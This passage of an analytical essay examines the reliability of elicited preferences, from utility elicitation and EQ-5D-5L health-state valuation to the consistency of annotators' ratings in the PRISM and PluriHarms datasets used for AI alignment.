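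These examples change the size of a utility but not the order of the outcomes, since everyone still prefers $200 to $80. The order can change too, as in the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. A person might choose a 90% chance of $40 over a 30% chance of $130, but name a higher certainty equivalent for the second gamble. A possible reason is scale compatibility, the tendency to focus on whatever matches the form of the answer. Someone answering in dollars may focus more on the $130. For preference data, a reversal is more serious than a change in size, because the data often record only which option is better.

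### When agreement means something

In method triangulation, agreement is stronger evidence if the methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. An analyst who asks for the certainty equivalents of two gambles, each with a 50% chance of winning, may obtain two sets of utilities that are consistent with each other. Both sets would still be too high if the respondent treats a 50% chance as 42%.

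In both the tradeoff and strength-of-preference methods, participants in effect judge whether two improvements feel equally large, so they might have used the same shortcut for both. Abdellaoui and colleagues added certainty equivalents because a different format should lead to different shortcuts. Agreement among all three methods is therefore harder to attribute to a shared shortcut. The methods weren't fully independent, though, since every participant answered the tradeoff questions first and the other methods used amounts from those answers.

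A disagreement between methods is also more useful when the analyst has predicted it. The two-thirds questions deviated in the direction that probability weighting implies, while the one-third questions didn't. Without that prediction, the analyst would have known only that one method differed from the other three, which isn't a reason to distrust it, because the other three could share a bias.

Scores for AI responses and choices between them can share a bias too, such as a preference for longer responses.

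### Can one correction fit everybody?

The 1992 parameters are medians, so they may not describe any given person. Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledged that probability weighting differs between people and that they applied one average curve to everybody because they lacked individual data. They argued that this was still better than expected utility, which applies a straight line to everybody. That is a fair defence for estimating a group's average utility, but it doesn't justify relabelling one person's answers, as the respondent who said $80 and then 50% illustrates.

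*Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2011) found that expected utility worked well when no outcome was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants. A correction applied to everyone would also have changed the answers of the other 60%. Andreoni and Sprenger also strongly rejected prospect theory's probability weighting and found that a direct preference for certainty explained their results more simply. If they are right, the correction in the 2001 paper may sometimes produce the right numbers for the wrong reason, so applying it to new questions is risky.

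Part of what looks like probability weighting may not be a bias at all. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, argues that changeable preferences can mimic it. Imagine a person who follows expected utility perfectly, but whose utility for x dollars is √x on half of all days and x² on the other half. These are their certainty equivalents for a chance of $200:

| Chance of $200 | On √x days | On x² days | Average | Average payout of the gamble |
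|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $63 | $33 | $20 |
| 90% | $162 | $190 | $176 | $180 |

On average, this person seems to overweight the small chance and underweight the large one, though they do neither on any given day. An analyst who saw only the averages would correct for a distortion that doesn't exist, so it's worth repeating questions first to find out how much a person's answers vary.

Changing the questions is an alternative to correcting the answers. *Equal Tails* (2015) proposes giving every option in a comparison the same range of outcomes. In the running example, the $80 option would no longer be certain and would also carry some chance of yielding nothing or $200. This removes the contrast between a sure thing and a gamble but makes the question more complicated.

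All of these methods assume that the respondent has one utility for $80, which the analyst must recover. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) question this assumption in *Difficult Decisions*. They found that choices which conflict with expected utility often also conflict with more flexible theories that assume people can rank every pair of options, which some participants apparently couldn't do. In a 2024 thesis, Lucia found that people were more likely to obey one of the central rules of expected utility when they chose quickly and felt confident. Both results suggest that some mismatches arise because the respondent has no settled answer to the question. A facilitator could ask whether that is the case, but a correction formula would produce a number either way.

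## Health-state valuation with and without an interviewer

Health economists have asked thousands of members of the public how good or bad they consider different states of health, so that health services can compare treatments for different illnesses. An interviewer is usually present. Software guides the interview and records every mouse click, so researchers can check both the interviewer's work and the respondent's answers. Health economists have also tried asking the same questions online without an interviewer.

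### Trading years of life for better health

The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do the activity), so five digits describe each of the 3,125 possible health states. For example, 13224 means no problems with mobility, moderate problems with self-care, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain or discomfort, and severe anxiety or depression. Researchers typically collect values for 86 states, with each respondent valuing ten, and estimate the rest with a statistical model.

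In the time trade-off task, the respondent compares ten years in a given state with a shorter life in full health. The software changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent considers the two lives about equally good. If six years in full health are as good as ten years in state 34232, that state has a value of 6/10 = 0.6. On this scale, full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

Some respondents would rather die than spend ten years in a severe state such as 55555. For them, the software adds ten years in full health to the start of both lives, so they have more years to give up. If a respondent judges x years in full health to be as good as ten years in full health followed by ten years in 55555, the value of 55555 is (x − 10)/10. An answer of four years gives −0.6, and an answer of zero gives the lowest possible value, −1. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing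 the composite time trade-off*, tested this combined method on 121 participants, 98% of whom found the instructions clear.

Respondents also complete a discrete choice experiment, in which they choose the better health state in each of seven pairs. Annotators make the same kind of judgment when they compare two AI responses.

Neither task has an answer key, but some answers are illogical. One state dominates another if it is better on at least one dimension and no worse on any other. State 12111 dominates 13224, so if we assume that everyone prefers fewer problems, a respondent who values 13224 above 12111 has made a mistake. The test doesn't apply to 12111 and 11122, because people can reasonably disagree about whether slight problems with self-care are worse than slight pain and anxiety.

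### Checking the interviewers

In the first national studies, conducted in Spain and the Netherlands in 2012 and 2013, some interviewers systematically obtained higher, lower or more inconsistent values than others. In Spain, 11 of the 32 interviewers recorded no state as worse than dead. An earlier pilot study had shown no such differences, but its interviewers were researchers who had helped develop the instructions.

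The EuroQol Group, the research network that developed the questionnaire, responded with a quality control process, which Ramos-Goñi, Oppe and colleagues (2016) describe in *Quality Control Process for EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies*. Interviewers explain the time trade-off by using life in a wheelchair as an example. The software flags an interview if any of the following is true:

1. The interviewer didn't show the part of the example about states worse than dead.
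2. The interviewer spent less than three minutes on the example.
3. The respondent spent less than five minutes on the ten tasks.
4. The respondent valued 55555 at least 0.5 higher than the state with the lowest value.

If four or more of an interviewer's first ten interviews are flagged, the researchers delete all ten and retrain the interviewer. If four or more of the next ten are flagged, the interviewer leaves the team. The limit is fairly generous because a flag can be the respondent's fault. In the Romanian study, *EQ-5D-5L*, one of 30 interviewers had to leave for not meeting the quality criteria.

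Interviewers who pass continue to receive feedback reports. These compare the average and spread of each interviewer's values, and the shares of zeros and negative values, with those of the rest of the team. The reports are not a test of whether the values are right, since preferences can differ between countries.

The feedback goes to the interviewer, not the respondent. In *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, interviewers were told to encourage respondents to think aloud but not to comment on answers that seemed illogical. In a facilitated elicitation, by contrast, the analyst would point out the contradiction. Later versions of the protocol let respondents review their ten states in order of value and mark any that look wrong. The researchers can then exclude those answers, but they don't ask for new ones.

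### What changed with quality control

Ramos-Goñi and colleagues compared the two early studies with quality-controlled follow-up studies in the same countries. All respondents in the comparison valued the same ten states.

| | Spain, before | Spain, after | Netherlands, before | Netherlands, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 89 | 196 | 107 | 205 |
| Interviews flagged | 87% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
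| Average time on the wheelchair example | 2.2 minutes | 11.0 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Respondents with at least one illogical pair of values | 48.3% | 25.1% | 43.9% | 19.5% |

In the Netherlands, the share of inconsistent respondents fell by more than half even though the explanation became slightly shorter. The improvement in Spain, where interviewers spent five times as long on the explanation, may therefore not be due only to the extra time.

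The follow-up studies also had smaller teams of new interviewers, three extra practice states, and a screen that asked respondents to confirm each answer. They used convenience samples instead of quotas from a panel, and in Spain, training increased from half a day to three days. The researchers argue that the practice states and the confirmation screen are unlikely to have made interviewers follow the script better. This is plausible, but both could have helped respondents avoid mistakes, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from monitoring interviewers.

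The test is strict, which may partly explain the rate of 20% to 25%. These ten states contain 25 pairs in which one state dominates the other, and a single illogical pair is enough to classify a respondent as inconsistent. Some pairs are also close. For example, 43555 and 55555 differ by one level of mobility and two levels of self-care, so small random variation in an attentive respondent's answers could reverse their order. The fourth flag avoids this problem by ignoring differences below 0.5.

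The researchers also looked for clusters of answers at particular values, which may show that respondents are taking shortcuts. *Comparing heuristic valuation processes* lists 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 as the values where clusters usually raise concern. The cluster for 55555 near zero shrank after quality control, but the one at the bottom of the scale grew:

| Value given to 55555 | Spain, before | Spain, after | Netherlands, before | Netherlands, after |
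|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 39% | 22% | 18% | 10% |
| −1 to −0.9 | 19% | 38% | 37% | 48% |

A respondent who doesn't know that values below zero are possible may stop at zero, so the first row probably reflects better explanations. The second row is harder to interpret. Some respondents may consider 55555 so bad that they would have gone below −1 if the task had allowed it, while others may have clicked to the end of the scale.

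Interviewers may also have influenced the answers, since the script requires them to discuss whether a state is worse than death. *Guidance or Misdirection*, on discrete choice experiments, warns that instructions and practice questions can change people's preferences as well as reduce their errors. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues acknowledge the concern but find it hard to see why inconsistent and clustered answers would be better. That is a fair reply about consistency, but a script that pushed every respondent in the same direction would also produce consistent answers and similar results across interviewers.

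### The same task without an interviewer

Jiang, Shaw and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, compared 1,134 Americans who had an interviewer with 501 who completed the valuation tasks online. Both groups did the same five practice tasks, and then each person valued ten health states from the same set of 86.

The researchers tried to replace the interviewer with software. An automated voice read each state aloud, and a tutorial made respondents click specific buttons before they could continue. Anyone who finished a task in under 15 seconds saw a message encouraging them to consider it more carefully. The researchers left out the final review of answers because they found it too difficult to explain without an interviewer.

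| | Interviewer | Interviewer, after exclusions | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents with at least one illogical pair | 31.8% | 16.0% | over 60% |
| Respondents with an illogical pair involving 55555 | 12.2% | 3.1% | 41.3% |
| Respondents who finished every task in three steps or fewer | 3.7% | 1.6% | 15.8% |
| Median time per task | 50 seconds | 50 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Answers that rated a state worse than dead | 22.7% | 24.0% | 2.8% |
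| Estimated value of 55555 | −0.31 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

The middle column leaves out 72 respondents who the interviewers thought hadn't understood the task, and 1,234 answers that other respondents withdrew during the review. Deleting answers can only reduce the number of illogical pairs, so the first column is the fairer comparison with the online group. The online rate is still about twice the rate in the first column, and more than three times as high for pairs involving 55555.

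Online respondents took almost as long per task as those with an interviewer, perhaps because they left the page open or because the task confused them. A minimum time for the whole survey would therefore have missed much of the problem.

The online answers would also lead to different health policies. The online value of 0.40 for 55555 means that ten years with extreme problems on every dimension are as good as four years in full health. Respondents with an interviewer considered this state worse than being dead, on average. Anxiety/depression was the second most important dimension in the interviews but the least important online, so a health service using the online values would give less weight to treatments for depression.

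Careless or confused answers could explain much of this difference. Online respondents valued the mildest states lower than interviewed respondents did, and valued all the other states higher. Suppose 40% of respondents ignore the state's description and give values that average 0.6. If the rest value a mild state at 0.95 and a severe one at −0.30, the group averages will be 0.81 and 0.06. Collecting more responses wouldn't help, because the careless or confused ones would still pull every state's average towards the same value.

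Two other results support this explanation. The online values were, on average, within 0.03 of the values from the 72 respondents who, according to the interviewers, hadn't understood the task. Online respondents who said the questions were easy to understand gave values no different from those of respondents who didn't, so asking people whether they understood would not have identified the problem.

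The study can't separate the effect of the interviewer from differences between the two groups. The online respondents came from survey panels and earned credit worth a few dollars, while the others received $30 in cash. The online group was also less healthy. After adjusting for measured characteristics, Jiang and colleagues still found that the odds of at least one illogical pair were 3.6 times as high online. They also describe an earlier experiment by Norman and colleagues, who recruited 107 people in person and randomly assigned them to one mode or the other. The online answers also clustered more at 0 and 1. This is better evidence that the interviewer makes a difference, though the sample was small.

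Better instructions may not solve the problem. *A time trade-off study to determine health-state utilities of transplant recipients* added an instructional video and a compulsory practice task to an online survey, but the researchers still had to exclude a relatively high proportion of the responses. Interviewers can work remotely, however. For *The EQ-5D-3L valuation study for Bermuda*, nine interviewers based in Trinidad and Tobago spoke to respondents by video call. The study cites earlier research in which video interviews gave similar results to in-person ones.

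Interviewers can also improve consistency by stopping an interview. *Experiences administering the EuroQol five-dimension five-level (EQ-5D-5L)* reports that interviewers in Kenya ended some interviews and replaced some participants who still didn't understand the practice tasks after repeated help. A supervisor recalled stopping about two interviews with people who couldn't read. Stopping interviews improves the data partly by removing people before they can give inconsistent answers, and the final dataset may not show that they were removed.

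### Three tests for choice surveys

Researchers also use discrete choice experiments to study preferences between treatments described by features such as effectiveness, side effects and cost. They commonly test the answers by repeating a question (a stability test), including a pair in which one option dominates the other, or checking for transitivity.

Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, gave researchers a program that runs six tests, including tests of stability and transitivity. They contacted 67 researchers who had published studies, and 21 sent back results from 55 datasets. Respondents failed the stability test most often. Only three datasets allowed a transitivity test, and nobody failed it. Three datasets are too few to say much about transitivity in general, but *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, an experiment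 with students, also found few violations and no tendency for cycles to run in a particular direction.

Failure rates on repeated questions differ widely between surveys. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 23% of 161 respondents changed their answer, which is the rate to expect if respondents choose the same option 87% of the time. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, 42% of answers changed, not far from the 50% that coin-flipping would produce.

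Usually fewer people fail a dominance test, because it requires no trade-off between features. The failure rate was 9% in the medication survey, 9% among 402 patients in *Personalized diabetes management*, and between 3% and 8% in four groups of students in *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*.

In *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018) calculated how often attentive people who sometimes make errors would fail a dominance test. In the logistic model of noisy choice, such people pick the worse option 5% of the time when the options differ in value by 3, and 27% of the time when they differ by 1. They obtained the data for the calculation from 14 studies, in which between 0% and 21% of respondents had failed. Only one study had a failure rate above 10%, and its test was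 faulty because neither option dominated the other.

Fewer people failed than the model predicted in seven of the 14 choice sets, and more failed than predicted in two. The other five showed no significant difference. This suggests that most failures need no special explanation, but the model was fitted to the same respondents' answers, which weakens the comparison. If many respondents answer at random, the estimated differences between options shrink towards zero and the predicted failure rate rises towards 50%. In one study, the estimates were so weak that the model predicted 49% failures even for the easiest possible test, so a high failure rate would have looked normal.

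### Should researchers exclude people who fail?

Tervonen and colleagues reviewed 28 studies with a dominance test, 46% of which excluded participants for failing it. They give three reasons for caution about such exclusions. The excluded people may differ from the rest, for example by having lower health literacy or numeracy. The remaining sample may no longer represent the population. And even people with rational preferences sometimes make errors, so one failure doesn't mean that a person's other answers are useless.

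A seemingly irrational choice may also have a good reason behind it. A respondent might pick the more expensive of two otherwise identical clinics because they assume a higher price means better care.

Exclusion also misses many of the people it is meant to catch, because someone who chooses at random passes a single dominance test half the time. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults* excluded the 19.8% of respondents who chose the dominated option, leaving 802. If everyone who failed was choosing at random, about as many random choosers would have passed, and they would make up about a quarter of the remaining sample. If the failures were instead occasional mistakes, excluding those respondents discarded a fifth of the sample for little benefit.

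In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas tested the two most common checks in four new surveys and concluded that both are unreliable for screening individuals. An alternative, the root likelihood test, did considerably better in all but one scenario. It calculates the geometric mean of the probabilities that a fitted model gives to the options a respondent chose. For four choices with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two options.

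This test uses all of a respondent's answers and needs no extra questions. But it measures how predictable the respondent is, so someone who always picks the cheapest option can score very well. It also needs a model of what the respondent cares about, which is easier to build for treatments with a fixed list of features than for AI responses.

The results of choice surveys often change little when participants who fail a test are excluded. Ten of the studies in the review by Tervonen and colleagues compared their results with and without those participants, and none found the model sensitive to the exclusion. One likely reason is that the excluded groups were small. Another is that random answers weaken all the estimated effects by a similar factor, so their relative importance stays about the same.

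Exclusions matter more in time trade-off studies, where the values themselves count. In the interviews that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the exclusions lowered the estimated value of 55555 from −0.31 to −0.40 and raised the number of states valued as worse than dead from 271 to 412. The exclusions also changed who was in the sample. The study's figures imply that interviewers judged 16% of Black respondents and 3.5% of white respondents not to have understood the task. The rate was 11% among people with no education beyond secondary school and 4% among those with more. The figures don't show whether the groups excluded more often found the task harder, received worse explanations, or were judged more strictly.

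*New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* reports excluding 84 respondents from the English data, which left 912. Of those excluded, 61 had valued 55555 no lower than the mildest state they saw, which is hard to defend as a preference. The other 23 had given all ten states the same value. Some of them may have been careless, but Ramos-Goñi and colleagues point out that a very religious person might sincerely refuse to give up any years of life. Such a person would value every state at 1, as would someone who clicked through the survey as quickly as possible.

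MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, note that there is still no standard for how many failed tests make a respondent's data unacceptable. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* took the sensible approach of fitting its model with and without the people who had failed each test. It found no important difference and kept everyone in the final analysis.

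## Repeated and near-repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Researchers who annotate text rarely plan consistency checks the way health economists do. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that report intra-annotator agreement, less than 0.07% of the main archive of research on language processing. The share is higher among papers that involve annotation, since many in the archive don't. More than half of the 56 are about machine translation, and 15 don't give enough information to work out how long annotators waited before repeating items. Papers that explain why items were repeated usually mention quality control, and none suggests that a changed answer could itself be informative.

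In the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, the least consistent of the 16 annotators repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%. The standard deviation between annotators was 4.3 points. With 200 items each, equally consistent annotators would show a standard deviation of about 3 points by chance, so a few bad annotators can't explain most of the inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar claim about people's ratings of AI systems. Few datasets of such ratings contain planned repeats, so they searched for accidental ones in two datasets that other researchers had collected for other purposes.

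### Finding repeats nobody planned

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to talk to 21 language models about topics of their choice. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. In later turns, the participant rated two responses from the model they had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings because it demands more thought than ranking.

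The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They rated requests to an AI system rather than its responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts by using an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions match. A pair needed a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which contains no exact repeats. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

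| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same annotator | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs that differed by 15 points or more | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within annotators, which they regard as more than ordinary noise. But if the differences followed a normal distribution centred on zero, about 32% would be at least that large, so random variation alone could produce a rate close to the one in PluriHarms.

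### Two rates that don't fit together

PRISM's overall inconsistency rate of only 20% is hard to reconcile with a median annotator who is inconsistent on more than half of their pairs. Both figures could hold for the same pairs if a few very consistent annotators supplied most of them, but the figures more likely describe different sets of pairs.

In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeat the analysis with the same similarity threshold but count 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683. Of these, 54.9% differ by at least 15 points, which is close to the median annotator's 56.4%. The average difference they report for PRISM, 23.7 points, also fits the larger set better. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce a 23.7-point average overall.

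The larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same question. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four answers to an opening prompt make six pairs, so there could be up to about 48,000 such pairs. They all pass the similarity test because the two answers share a prompt. A participant who gives one model's answer 80 and another's 40 isn't contradicting themselves, because the task was to tell the answers apart. So the 56.4% is poor evidence that the typical annotator is inconsistent.

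The smaller set has the same problem to a lesser degree. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed its 136 inconsistent pairs down as follows:

| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses | 65 |
| Same model | 44 |

So more than half of the 136 pairs involve two different responses. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated only prompts, the overall rate and the median annotator's rate are almost the same.

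### Forty-four identical responses

The scores in the last 44 pairs differ by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a correct explanation about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) at 89 and 15.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs because their scores disagreed, so the pairs show that large contradictions happen but not how often. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many identical responses received similar scores. If all 547 consistent pairs in the smaller set were identical responses from the same model, the rate would be 44 out of 591, or 7%. If only 44 of the 547 were, it would be 50%.

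Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but some may come from the same screen. In later turns, participants saw two responses from one model, and these could be identical. Several of the published examples look like the middle or end of a conversation. In one, a participant thanked the model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which said "You're welcome!" and then mentioned investing money. This person is unlikely to have held the same conversation twice and got the same reply.

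A participant who sees two copies of a response may score one and ignore the other. If the slider started in the middle, the ignored copy would get 50, and four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. A score left at the default would be a fault in the data, but it wouldn't show that the participant's opinion had changed.

Such a pair would also do little damage in training. Turning the scores into a preference would make one copy "chosen" and the other "rejected", but a reward model gives identical responses to the same conversation identical scores. The training loss from the first section is then always −log σ(0), or about 0.69, so the pair doesn't change the model. Contradictory scores from separate conversations could do more harm if the participant also scored the competing responses differently.

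### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four classes, each with its own remedy:

| Class | Pairs | Meaning | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
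| Measurement artefact | 4 | The annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The annotator has a real view that isn't yet firm | Use the answer for training |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from Converse's 1964 research on public opinion. He found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, and concluded that many had no stable opinion to report. People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the ratings of the greeting as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would justify scores from 10 to 100.

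The idea of constructed preferences comes from research on decision making, including the work on preference reversals described earlier. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a different impression stood out each time. In one of the measurement artefacts, a model only repeated the user's prompt, and its reply received scores of 47 and 1.

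Ghafouri and colleagues classified each pair by the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of the scores, whether the judging criteria could conflict, and whether a stable preference was plausible. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight pairs about facts and none of the other 18 pairs. They take this as evidence that the classes are meaningful, but it mostly follows from their method, because they treated generic content as a sign of a non-attitude.

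A model is more likely to give the same response word for word to "Hello" than to a question about slavery. Greetings will therefore be common among identical responses however people rate them, so their large number doesn't show that people rate greetings less consistently.

Other researchers might also sort the pairs differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. When two specialists working with Abercrombie and colleagues labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their agreement ranged across tasks from a kappa of 0.02, hardly better than chance, to 0.47. Disagreement about how to classify items makes it hard to apply a remedy that depends on their class.

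### Seven pairs of prompts

The 673 PluriHarms rating pairs come from only seven prompt pairs, each rated by up to 100 annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the prompt pairs equivalent in meaning and thought one prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. They called an annotator strongly inconsistent if the annotator's scores differed by more than 30 points on an equivalent pair, or if the annotator scored the prompt they considered less harmful more than 15 points higher in one of the others.

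| Topic of the two prompts | More harmful prompt, according to the paper | Average rating, first prompt | Average rating, second prompt | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | neither | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Looking for security flaws in an app | neither | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | neither | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Gaining children's trust online | first | 85.9 | 79.5 | 3% |
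| School records | second | 28.4 | 51.1 | 7% |
| Cruelty to a cat | second | 68.2 | 74.2 | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury | second | 63.1 | 68.4 | 11% |

By this measure, 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent, about a third of the headline rate. The headline count of 240 includes about 106 pairs that the appendix counts as consistent because the annotator rated the more harmful prompt clearly higher.

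Similar prompts were expected to differ in harm, because Li and colleagues designed the dataset that way. A language model wrote eleven versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers then selected 150 prompts, with at most two from the same starting prompt. A search for similar wording will tend to find these pairs. *Correction as Annotation* handles the same problem more cautiously. When its author loosened the matching of Latin word sequences to 50% similarity, agreement on sentence structure collapsed, and the paper treats that figure as a check on the method's limits rather than a measure of consistency.

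The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of the annotators' pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues call this direct evidence of constructed preferences, because only the wording had changed. However, if one wording generally sounded more alarming, its average rating should be higher. For the security prompts, the averages are only about one point apart, even though 22% of annotators gave very different scores. Some annotators must have scored one wording higher while others scored it lower, a pattern that random variation would also produce.

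The reactor prompts do have different averages. One annotator rated them 100 and 0. The first asks how to increase the reaction while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider these the same request, but someone might read the second as an engineering question. Only one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent.

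There is no comparison with exact repeats, so we can't tell how much of the 24% came from the wording. If annotators had rated the same reactor prompt twice, perhaps 5% or perhaps 20% would have changed their score by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two equivalent pairs of prompts. Two people (about 13%) changed at least one score by 15 points or more. Yet the paper reports that the average rating shifted by 17.7 points between the two versions, which is hard to reconcile with only two people making large changes.

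### Do consistent annotators see more harm?

To examine the consequences of inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure that doesn't involve repeats. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the annotator's ratings.

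The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme has prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a sign of stable preferences. Annotators with below-median ratios rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient.

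But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, so an annotator who notices the difference will get a higher ratio. An annotator who rates nearly everything in a theme at 100 will get a ratio close to zero. Suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of harmless, borderline and severe prompts, and that half the prompts on a theme are borderline and half are severe. Two annotators apply fixed rules and would repeat every answer exactly:

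| Annotator | Harmless | Borderline | Severe | Average rating | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 1.1 |

Both annotators are perfectly consistent, but only the strict one looks that way, while the lenient one looks slightly worse than random. Dividing by the annotator's own variance corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale everywhere, but it doesn't remove this ceiling effect. In themes that mix harmless and borderline prompts, the lenient annotator would look more consistent than the strict one.

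The paper and its appendices report no test for a ceiling effect, such as repeating the analysis without annotators who gave many ratings near 100. In a statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for 4.5 times as much variance as differences between annotators, which suggests that the content of the themes matters. Themes would differ in this way if some mix mild and severe prompts more than others. This result doesn't show how much of the −0.65 correlation is due to the ceiling, but the correlation isn't good evidence that lenient annotators have less stable opinions.

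### Flipped harm labels

According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The appendix supports smaller numbers. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the annotators, so removing one half would shift the average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

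To reach a verdict on each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, it does not measure the effect of removing inconsistent annotators alone.

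Some verdicts would flip even if the researchers removed annotators at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which people often disagree. If 53 out of 100 annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority the other way about 21% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't compare their result with removing a random half, so we don't know how many of the 17 flips are due to inconsistency.

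Whatever its cause, the difference in average ratings means this filter would mostly remove lenient annotators. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to study disagreements about harm, and found that annotators' education, political views and experience of online abuse predicted part of the differences in their ratings. A developer who used the filter to remove noise could therefore remove one side of a disagreement.

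### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that careless annotators caused the inconsistencies they found. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently. This would be a strong reply, but they report no analysis of attention checks. They also argue that inconsistency depends on wording and content, which simple carelessness wouldn't explain. The 44 PRISM pairs can't support this, because we don't know how many consistent repeats there were of each type. The equivalent PluriHarms prompts offer some support, since only 5% of annotators were strongly inconsistent about Goldman Sachs, compared with more than 20% about security and reactors. But annotators who are unsure how harmful a prompt is will also vary more than those who are sure it is harmless.

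They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio, and inferred that developers can't solve the problem by screening out certain kinds of people. That inference is reasonable, but the finding doesn't rule out carelessness as a cause, because careless annotators can have any education or political views.

Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for example by giving each annotator their own error rate or each item its own level of difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that the four classes need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. This is their best argument, because a model can't tell the two apart from a single rating of each item, however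 many parameters it has. A project would have to repeat and reword some items on purpose to distinguish them.

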